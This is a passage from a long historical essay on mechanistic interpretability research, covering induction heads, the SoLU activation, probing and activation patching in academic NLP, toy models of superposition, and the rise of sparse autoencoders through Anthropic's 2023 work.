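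With two attention layers, later heads can use the output of earlier ones. This allows the induction circuit, which continues "Marta" with "Kowalska". After reading A B A, the model predicts B. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a random sequence repeated three times. Knowledge of which words usually go together could not help, but the heads still attended to the right places.

The analysis did not extend to feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a normal transformer's weights. Each neuron in them applies a non-linear function to its input, so researchers can't just multiply the weights to get a table of words. They first have to know what the neurons respond to. The team could often work this out in InceptionV1, but had little success with language models. Many attention heads also interact with the feed-forward layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method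 covered less than a third of a normal model's weights.

### The induction-heads study

The team couldn't work out a large model's computations directly, so it looked for indirect evidence of what induction heads do there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict a text better as they process more of it. The paper proposed that induction heads, or similar heads that use less exact matches, might be responsible for most of this ability.

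"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined 34 models at various points in training, comparing the prediction error at the 500th token of a passage with the error at the 50th. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as it does early on. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump.

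After the jump, for example, a model tested on the opening of *Harry Potter* was better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley", so an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so the team also intervened. An attention head finds earlier words by comparing what it needs with a list of numbers at each position, called a key. In a normal model, the key for a position in the first layer contains nothing about the previous word, which is why an induction circuit needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could include part of the one before it:

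new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

The team also removed individual attention heads from small models, more than 50,000 times in total. These tests gave strong causal evidence that induction heads produce almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers.

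The evidence is weaker for larger models. The team could not run the removal experiments on its full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. It did find an induction head in one of these models that matched words across English, French and German, so these heads can do more than copy. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the jump might occur when layers learn to build on one another. In that case, induction heads would be only one of several results, and other mechanisms could account for much of the improvement.

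Anthropic's resources mattered for part of this study, because few outsiders in early 2022 had a series of large language models with copies saved throughout training. But the stronger evidence came from experiments that established causation in models with one to six layers, which a university group could probably have trained.

### Training a more readable network

In 2022, the team tried the remedy of changing the network itself. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) describes transformers with a new activation function, the non-linear function that each feed-forward neuron applies to its input. The standard one works on each neuron separately, whereas the new one, SoLU, makes neurons in a layer compete:

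SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share. The shares in a layer add up to 1, and the largest values get by far the largest shares. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. If a feature sets its own neuron to 4 and the others are at 0, SoLU reduces the 4 to about 3.5. If the feature instead sets four neurons to 1, SoLU reduces each of them to about 0.18. Features with their own neuron keep most of their strength, so training should favour them.

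SoLU seemed to make neurons easier to interpret. In randomised, blinded tests, people looked briefly at neurons and judged whether each one responded to something recognisable. About 40–60% of neurons passed in the SoLU models, depending on model size, compared with 30–40% in ordinary models.

But SoLU also made the models worse at predicting text, according to a LessWrong summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. The team restored the models' performance by adding layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size. This also undid some of SoLU's effect. In the example, four neurons are at 0.18 and four are at 0. Normalisation turns these values into 1 and −1, so the spread-out feature is strong again.

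The models could therefore still use superposition, through activations so small that a researcher might overlook them. The team saw this as evidence that superposition was real, and warned that SoLU might make some features easier to read by hiding others. Even in the best case, about 40% of neurons made no sense on a quick look. The team next studied superposition in toy models. It had no workable way to split up a feed-forward layer until its work on sparse autoencoders in 2023.

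### The size of the team

Neither company seems to have published yearly headcounts for this period, but the author lists give a rough idea of the team's size. *Zoom In* has six authors, all from OpenAI. Anthropic's papers credit people from across the company, so their full author lists overstate the team's size, but the papers also mark the core contributors. Elhage and colleagues name three core researchers and four core infrastructure contributors. One person is in both groups, so there are six people, or seven with Olah. The induction-heads paper has eight, again including Olah. The infrastructure contributors may have spent much of their time on other projects.

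| Date | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 6 | Authors of *Zoom In* (OpenAI) |
| December 2021 | 7 | Core contributors and Olah (Anthropic) |
| March 2022 | 8 | Core contributors and Olah (Anthropic) |
| Start of 2023 | about 7 at most | Estimate from later hiring figures (Anthropic) |
| April 2024 | 17 | Anthropic's own count |

The group seems to have stayed at roughly the same size for three years, though the numbers are not strictly comparable. It began to expand rapidly only in 2023.

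### Backing without a method

The order of events partly supports the institutional view, because OpenAI and then Anthropic paid for this research for years before anyone had a method that could handle a feed-forward layer. A funder who required a scalable method first would have turned the team down. Through slow work by hand, researchers also identified superposition as the main obstacle and learned what kind of tool they needed.

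Yet this backing did not make the field take off, and the term "mechanistic interpretability" was still rare in publications from 2022. Induction heads were an advance, but they are a mechanism of attention, and the team remained stuck on the feed-forward layers despite a new employer and much better models to study. This is what one would expect if a lack of tools was holding the field back. But a team of about seven is a weak test of whether institutions mattered, because a team of seventy might have found a method sooner.

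Anthropic also deserves only part of the credit for the research it paid for. Olah had been working on circuits for about three years when the company began, and *Zoom In* had already laid out the main ideas. Anthropic gave him the means to continue and the time to adapt those ideas to language models.

Olah and colleagues expected a tool to drive the field's growth. They argued that new sciences often begin when an instrument shows the world in finer detail, as the microscope did with cells. But they noted that scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through it. The Circuits articles were an attempt to do for the study of neural networks what Hooke's drawings had done for microscopy.

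Anyone could download InceptionV1, and an OpenAI website displayed images of what its neurons responded to. Distill's open chat group grew from more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out to more than 600 by the time of *Curve Circuits*. But the thread still lists only nine participants, including all six people who wrote *Zoom In*. Some outsiders may have published elsewhere, since the existing authors decided what to include. Even so, the small number of participants suggests that access and enthusiasm were not enough to turn many outsiders into contributors.

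One explanation is that outsiders had no salary to support months of work on ten neurons, which would mean that the shortage was of institutions. Another is that the tools were still poor. The method resembled the early DNA techniques that needed "golden hands", and a less laborious one would have let many of the 600 take part in their spare time. Both explanations are probably right, because better tools reduce the paid labour a project needs.

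The field also lost two institutions in 2021. Distill stopped publishing new work that summer, but the journal was not essential, since Anthropic put its papers on its own website. The break-up of the OpenAI group had a greater effect. No further articles appeared in the Circuits thread, although its overview had covered only the first five layers of InceptionV1. The network and the published techniques were still available, but the people who had led the project were no longer working on it together. Language models were also becoming more exciting to study, so the project might have faded even if the group had stayed together.

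The original team had noticed gaps in the range of angles covered by the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, and could only partly explain them. In 2024, a study applied a better tool, sparse autoencoders, to the same network and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps of this kind.

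## Language-model analysis in academia: similar methods under different institutions

While Olah's team was studying InceptionV1, other researchers were studying the internals of language models. They worked mostly at universities, in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. By 2020 they had a popular workshop, a track at their main conference and many of the methods that mechanistic researchers later used. In 2021 mechanistic researchers turned to language models too, with money from AI companies and from charities worried about AI risk. If the two communities had much the same tools, any difference in their growth should be evidence of how their institutions affected it.

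### An academic field before 2020

Researchers have tried to look inside language networks for decades. Barez and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. NLP researchers began to publish focused studies of this kind around 2016. Older language systems had relied on linguistic concepts that people supplied, such as parts of speech. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), much of the new work tried to find out how neural networks captured those same concepts. For example, a translation network might learn to distinguish verbs from other words without being given part-of-speech labels.

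The first BlackboxNLP workshop, held alongside the EMNLP conference in 2018, received 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to its organisers (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2019). The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop first drew a crowd of that size in 2025. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

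Interpretability was the fastest-growing track at ACL and EMNLP among those that had existed since 2020. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 interpretability papers at the two conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a rise of 78%, or about 21% a year. Most citations of these papers came from outside the subfield. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, most of whom did not work on interpretability, and 133 called it important. People who care about a topic are more likely to answer a survey about it, but the citations also suggest that other NLP researchers were paying attention.

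### Probing

The community's best-known method was probing, which tests whether a network's activations contain a given piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of singular and plural. She runs a few thousand sentences through it, records the activations at every noun in one layer, and labels each noun by hand. She then trains a simple classifier, the probe, on part of the data:

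probability of plural = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but doesn't change the language model. If the probe then correctly classifies 95% of nouns that were not in its training data, when guessing would get half of them right, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. The weights w are also a direction in the space of activations, so a linear probe gives the researcher a candidate for a feature.

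A probe's result can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the two communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that badly designed probes often seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. A model may also contain information that it never uses, so some NLP researchers removed or altered the information and checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

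### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a particular activation to produce its output. A researcher copies the activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and "The capital of Austria is" with "Vienna". A researcher runs the Polish prompt and saves the activations. She then runs the Austrian prompt, but replaces the activations at one word and one layer with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Warsaw", the replaced activations must have carried the information about the country. The table gives invented figures for a model that assigns "Warsaw" a probability of 90% after the Polish prompt and 1% after the Austrian one. The last column is the share of that 89-point gap that the swap closes.

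| Activations swapped into the Austrian run | Probability of "Warsaw" | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Country name, layer 5 | 80% | 89% |
| Country name, layer 20 | 3% | 2% |
| Final word ("is"), layer 5 | 2% | 1% |
| Final word ("is"), layer 20 | 85% | 94% |

At layer 5 the relevant information is still at the country's name, and by layer 20 it has reached the final word, where the model makes its prediction. Something in the layers between must have moved it, and the researcher can now patch individual attention heads in those layers to find out which ones did.

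Mechanistic researchers use patching constantly, but NLP researchers used it first. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Vig and colleagues on gender bias in language models and one by Geiger and colleagues on how networks handle negation when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the same framework to organise a history of causal work on neural networks that begins in 1986.

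Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's early transformer papers and now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, credited patching to a later paper, by Meng and colleagues in 2022. Even that paper was linked to the older community through Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, who co-wrote both it and Vig's paper.

### How the newcomers arrived

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that two communities exist by historical accident. In 2020, machine learning still largely meant computer vision. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at that year's ICML referred to the main vision conference as to any ACL conference. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, so Olah's work on circuits was clearly different. He has recalled a senior colleague at Google who was so tired of saliency maps that he dismissed all interpretability, and Olah hoped that a new name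 would persuade such people to reconsider.

NLP researchers had mostly used probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons, and had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's view, the Circuits team's goals and methods continued existing work in the field when the team turned to language models in 2021.

The people who followed the team often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Many believed that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. They had their own training scheme, MATS, and grants from charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Student societies at elite universities discussed AI risk and interpretability.

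Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI alignment argued against publishing research, because a better understanding of models might help companies build more dangerous ones. Academics seldom appeared on the forums, many because they did not know that the other community existed, though their absence may have made them seem uninterested.

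### The complaints of reinvention

The dispute became public in 2023, as mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences. Belinkov complained that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel said that many claims in one post, apart from its use of an autoencoder, had appeared in print before, and he suspected that many of the findings did not need the autoencoder. Newcomers could easily miss this older work because popular guides to the field often began their review of language models in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe include Nanda's reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, among these guides.

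Some criticism came from inside AI safety. Stephen Casper argued in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) that the safety community had repeatedly given new names to problems other researchers were already studying. Machine learning researchers had been studying the "entanglement" of several concepts in the same neurons since at least 2012. In 2016 Arora and colleagues used "superposition" to describe how a word's several meanings share one list of numbers. SoLU, Anthropic's attempt to make neurons more readable by having them suppress one another, had a precedent in AlexNet, a 2012 vision network whose neurons suppressed their neighbours. Casper had often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start projects and not spend much time reading. He acknowledged that Anthropic's later work on superposition discussed earlier research much more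 thoroughly.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also point to precedents for sparse autoencoders. They list seven papers from 2018 onwards as evidence of a long-standing interest in sparse coding, which rewrites data so that only a few numbers are active at a time. These are looser precedents than the ones for patching. Four of the seven papers deal with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and another is about whether sparse attention is easier to interpret. Making word embeddings readable is a much smaller task than splitting up the activations of a large language model. The papers show that the older community had the general idea, but not that it had the tool.

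Mechanistic researchers and their allies have answered some of the complaints. One reader told Casper that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. Another objected to the word "reinventing" because circuits research only resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and added that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Mechanistic researchers have also argued that much academic work had different aims from theirs. They wanted to know what algorithm the network had learned, while academic researchers often rated an explanation by whether people found it helpful, or looked for tidy structures such as syntax trees.

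These answers are partly fair, since two groups can study the same topic without doing the same thing, and nobody can read everything. But they don't explain the case of patching, a technique the older community had two years before the paper that Nanda credited.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 many researchers could not say what made a piece of work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word:

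- The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- The broad technical meaning covers any description of a network's internals.
- The narrow cultural meaning covers whatever the newer community produces.
- The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

Here is how four kinds of work fare under these definitions.

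| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's induction-heads study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues' patching study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP group's probe for plural nouns, with no intervention | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP group's study of which input words affected an answer | No | No | No | Yes |

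The patching study meets both technical definitions, including the stricter one, but its authors did not belong to the newer community. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by culture, based on how the lead authors entered the field and whom they know. Andreas had similarly guessed in a post that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network". In his 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted patching as mechanistic but excluded the work of Meng and colleagues, who used patching to edit facts in a model.

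Academics had practical reasons to adopt the label. Prospective doctoral students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and funders were offering grants for it. Using the label also showed the newcomers that an academic was part of their conversation. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that it had therefore come to cover both communities, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in 2025 that academia had not broadly adopted it. Both may be right, since the term could be fashionable among people who study language models and still be rare in journals.

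### Did institutions make the difference?

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the newcomers for neglecting earlier work, but they concede that the mechanistic community is "responsible for its newfound popularity", where "its" refers to interpretability as a whole. They also mention the community's energy and resources. NLP researchers already had probes, patching and studies of attention heads. If interpretability took off only when people with new money, training and forums arrived, as their account suggests, a lack of tools can't have been holding it back.

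The argument depends on the two communities having grown at different rates, which is hard to measure. They were most clearly separate from 2021 to 2023. In 2023 ACL and EMNLP accepted 160 interpretability papers, while the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study accepted only 13 on mechanistic interpretability. The 160 include studies of models' behaviour as well as their internals, and most mechanistic research was still on forums, where nobody counted it. Still, the figures suggest that academic interpretability was already active. Later counts mix the two groups, because academics were also using the "mechanistic" label by the time such papers were multiplying at conferences.

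The communities' tools also differed. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads, but Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and that it excited NLP researchers. Mechanistic researchers studying attention also supported their claims with interventions more often. They had a theory that networks consist of features and circuits, along with techniques for looking for them, a combination similar to the package Fujimura found in cancer research. A beginner could pick a behaviour in a small model and search for its circuit. Part of the newcomers' advantage may therefore have been a supply of doable problems, which is neither money nor a new tool.

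The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, because the newcomers took up language models just as these became the most important systems in AI. The boom alone doesn't explain why so many recruits joined the new community rather than NLP, whose researchers studied the same models and had started several years earlier. But more capable models also made the arguments about AI risk more persuasive. People who became worried about AI would naturally look for others with the same worry, and the charities that funded the work shared it. If so, the institutions mattered, but they existed because of concern about AI risk.

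Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community and presented their paper at BlackboxNLP. People whose work has been overlooked are likely to notice similarities more readily than differences. But they discussed the subject with Olah and Nanda, and Casper reached a similar verdict from the newcomers' side, using mostly different examples. Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of the precedents is therefore probably reliable. Their judgement that the newcomers' methods directly continued NLP research is more open to doubt, because the parallel with sparse coding is loose.

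Academic institutions could also hinder mechanistic research. Mechanistic researchers have said that their work was hard to publish because it was often qualitative and did not fit the usual pattern of beating a benchmark. Doctoral students need publications, so a sensible supervisor might have advised them against it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, ACL's policy on preprints (papers posted online before peer review) also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to its conferences. ACL has since relaxed the policy. Researchers could publish blog posts without peer review or a waiting period.

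The comparison therefore moderately supports the institutional view. Probing and patching were public, and anyone with a modest computer could have tried them on a small model. Yet few people outside academia did so before there were forums, mentors and grants for them. The new institutions seem to have brought in more researchers, but that doesn't mean they started the research. The comparison also doesn't show whether as many people would have joined without induction heads or the later work on sparse autoencoders.

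### The divide in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 the communities still met at different venues. According to the slides for Saphra and Wiegreffe's talk, mechanistic researchers rarely came to ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. Nanda had conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023 that when his community tried to publish in peer-reviewed venues, it mainly targeted general machine learning conferences.

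Joint work has since become common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has co-authors from Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as academics such as Mor Geva, who has long worked on language models, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the 2020 patching paper. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes a meeting that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised for academic and industry researchers. Potts, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the patching paper with Geiger, refers to "all of us in the field" and complains that outsiders doubt or dismiss everyone's work.

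The methods have also mixed. Critics had accused the newer community of reinventing probes, which Nanda, one of its leaders, now recommends. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple and boring but effective.

Writers increasingly use "mechanistic interpretability" in its broader sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately includes earlier and parallel research in NLP and computer vision. Saphra herself co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, with Geva, other academics and a researcher affiliated with Anthropic. The survey describes scattered communities that have increasingly converged under one term, and includes work from the 1980s and 1990s in the field's history.

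*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still links mechanistic interpretability closely to Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, but notes that academic laboratories increasingly pursue it. It also reports a newer split between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full scientific explanation of neural networks and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants interventions for particular problems.

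## Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team showed that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could split the feed-forward layer of a small language model into features. A few weeks earlier, five researchers outside the large AI companies had published results from nearly the same method, and they could train an SAE in under an hour on one graphics card. If any tool made the field grow, it was probably the SAE. Researchers trained much larger SAEs in 2024. Later work has qualified many of the early results.

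### Superposition in a toy model

Nobody had clearly shown that networks use superposition until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and h is the shorter list. W is a table of weights whose columns are the features' directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives a reading for each feature. The offsets in b raise or lower these readings, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared error of the recovered list, weighting errors on important features more heavily.

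With five features and two numbers in h, how the network stored the features depended on how rare they were. If all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. If each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than there were numbers in h.

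A network that has a single number, h, for two equally important features can store one feature and always guess the average value of the other. Or it can store both in opposite directions, so that a positive h means one feature and a negative h means the other. Sharing h this way causes errors only when both features are present and partly cancel out. If both are always present, storing one feature gives an average squared error of 0.08 and sharing gives 0.33. If each is present a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003. On this calculation, sharing is better once each feature is present less than about 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues saw sudden switches of this kind in trained networks as they varied the features' rarity and importance.

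They cautioned that it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks. But the experiments needed little computing power, and they published a notebook so that others could repeat some of them. Other researchers have since used similar toy models to study different questions. For example, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained versions with 1,000 features and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small.

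### Why Anthropic gave up on cleaner networks

After SoLU only partly worked, Anthropic's team kept trying to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that the team trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time. This got rid of superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) uses a small example to explain why training can produce neurons with more than one meaning. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model is certain a quarter of the time and has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always has to guess between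 two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The Anthropic team concluded that changing the network's design would not solve the problem for language models, and concentrated on recovering features from models that were already trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on activations saved from a language model. The language model itself stays the same. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) imagines a model that predicts "prince" because its activations contain a "royal" direction at strength 2, a "male" direction at 0.5 and a "young" direction at 3. Researchers can see only the sum of these, so they have to find both the directions and the strengths. The SAE computes the strengths first and then tries to rebuild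 the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

- x is the list of n activations from the language model.
- f is the list of m feature strengths. There are usually more features than activations, so m is larger than n.
- W_e, the encoder, is a table with one row for each feature. Multiplying it by the activations gives a reading for each feature.
- b_e is a list of m offsets. A negative offset keeps a feature at zero unless its reading is high enough.
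- W_d, the decoder, is a table with one column for each feature. The column is that feature's direction, and it always has length 1.
- b_d is a list of n numbers that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.
- x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts W_e, W_d and both sets of offsets to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first part is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, summed over the whole list. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues average the squared differences instead of summing them, which only changes the suitable value of λ. A higher λ penalizes active features more, so the SAE uses fewer of them and rebuilds the activations less accurately. The directions need a fixed length because the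 SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

In the earlier example, two neurons represent three features 120 degrees apart, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has learned these directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, all the offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1. If the activations are x = (2, 0), the readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 2, which recovers x exactly. The squared error is 0 and the penalty is 0.1 × 2, so the loss is 0.2.

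The strengths (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, because the contributions of the second and third directions add up to (−1, 0). With more features than neurons, there are always many such equally accurate solutions. The penalty is 0.5 for (3, 1, 1) and 0.2 for (2, 0, 0), so training favours the solution with one active feature. This assumes that real features are sparse. If all three features were present at strengths (3, 1, 1), the SAE would give the wrong answer.

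The penalty also gives the SAE a better score for slightly underestimating a strength. At a strength of 1.95 instead of the correct 2, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195. The total is 0.1975, slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct answer. Lee Sharkey, one of the first researchers to use SAEs on language models, later pointed out that SAEs should be expected to systematically underestimate strengths for this reason.

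Training does not label the features. Researchers get thousands of directions and have to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it and its effect on the model's output.

### From the visual cortex to language models

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual cortex represents an image with a few active cells out of a large set. Learning such a set from data became known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, and researchers developed many algorithms for it over the next two decades.

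In 2021, Olshausen also worked with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun on an early attempt to apply dictionary learning to transformers, using the activations of a 12-layer language model. According to Bricken and colleagues, the 2021 dictionary had fewer features than the activations had dimensions, so it did not address superposition. Few people followed up on the work at the time.

The toy-model paper gave researchers a reason to look for a larger set of features. Three months later, in December 2022, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety start-up Conjecture published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from twice as many features as there were dimensions and checked whether an SAE could recover the features. It recovered almost all of them when λ was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten, although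 the researchers had thought it might well find other directions that rebuilt the data just as accurately. It also worked when the dictionary had up to eight times as many features as the data.

Nobody knows in advance which features a real language model contains, so the team's best idea for checking their SAEs was to train several of different sizes and compare them. Because there are many ways to learn wrong features but only one way to learn the right ones, two SAEs that agree are probably both right. On a small six-layer language model, the SAEs often disagreed, though Sharkey later suspected that the team had not trained them for long enough. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describes a follow-up from early 2023 in which a far smaller language model gave results much closer to those from the artificial data.

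The Conjecture team published its unfinished results so that others could start work. It also worried that an SAE for the largest models could cost more than the models themselves, because it had very weak evidence that a model with 256 numbers at each position might represent more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving the 100,000 figure, because many readers took it more seriously than the evidence deserved. He estimated that the report had brought research on superposition forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

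### Five researchers and one graphics card

Conjecture kept its code private, so outsiders had to rebuild the experiment. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the work on artificial data in June 2023 and came with public code. By then the original three had left Conjecture. Sharkey later supervised a project with four others, two of whom, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith, had worked on the replication.

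In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mostly studied the running total that each layer adds to, which has 512 numbers at each position in the smaller model. They trained each SAE on 5 million to 50 million lists of activations.

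To measure whether people could understand the features, they used a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 reads a few passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the feature's actual activity, so a description that predicts perfectly scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. A feature for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and one for parts of names scored 0.33. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

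On average, the SAE's features scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and almost gone by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, but also that GPT-4 may have trouble describing features that mainly affect the output.

They also tested whether the model used the features, and found good evidence that it used at least some of them. In a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should predict "Bob". The team used activation patching to make it predict a different name, but swapped individual features instead of whole lists of activations. This took fewer swaps than using directions from a standard statistical method. In a separate test, they removed a feature that was active on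 apostrophes, which mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

The SAEs still lost a lot of information. When the team replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. The method also worked poorly on feed-forward layers, where many features never became active.

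### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic's paper came out on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the one by Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. They trained on 8 billion lists of activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used, and found that more data made the features sharper. Many features stopped responding to anything during training, so the team periodically reset them to match data that the SAE was rebuilding badly.

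One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the team set the feature to its highest value after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the closest match responded to a mixture of languages.

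The team knew it had picked an easy example, so it also tested randomly chosen features. One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons on a scale that went up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron responded to. The sample was small and the scorer had helped write the paper, but the difference is very large.

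When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the layer. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with such figures, since the remaining few per cent may depend on a great many rare features.

### Features of the model or of the text?

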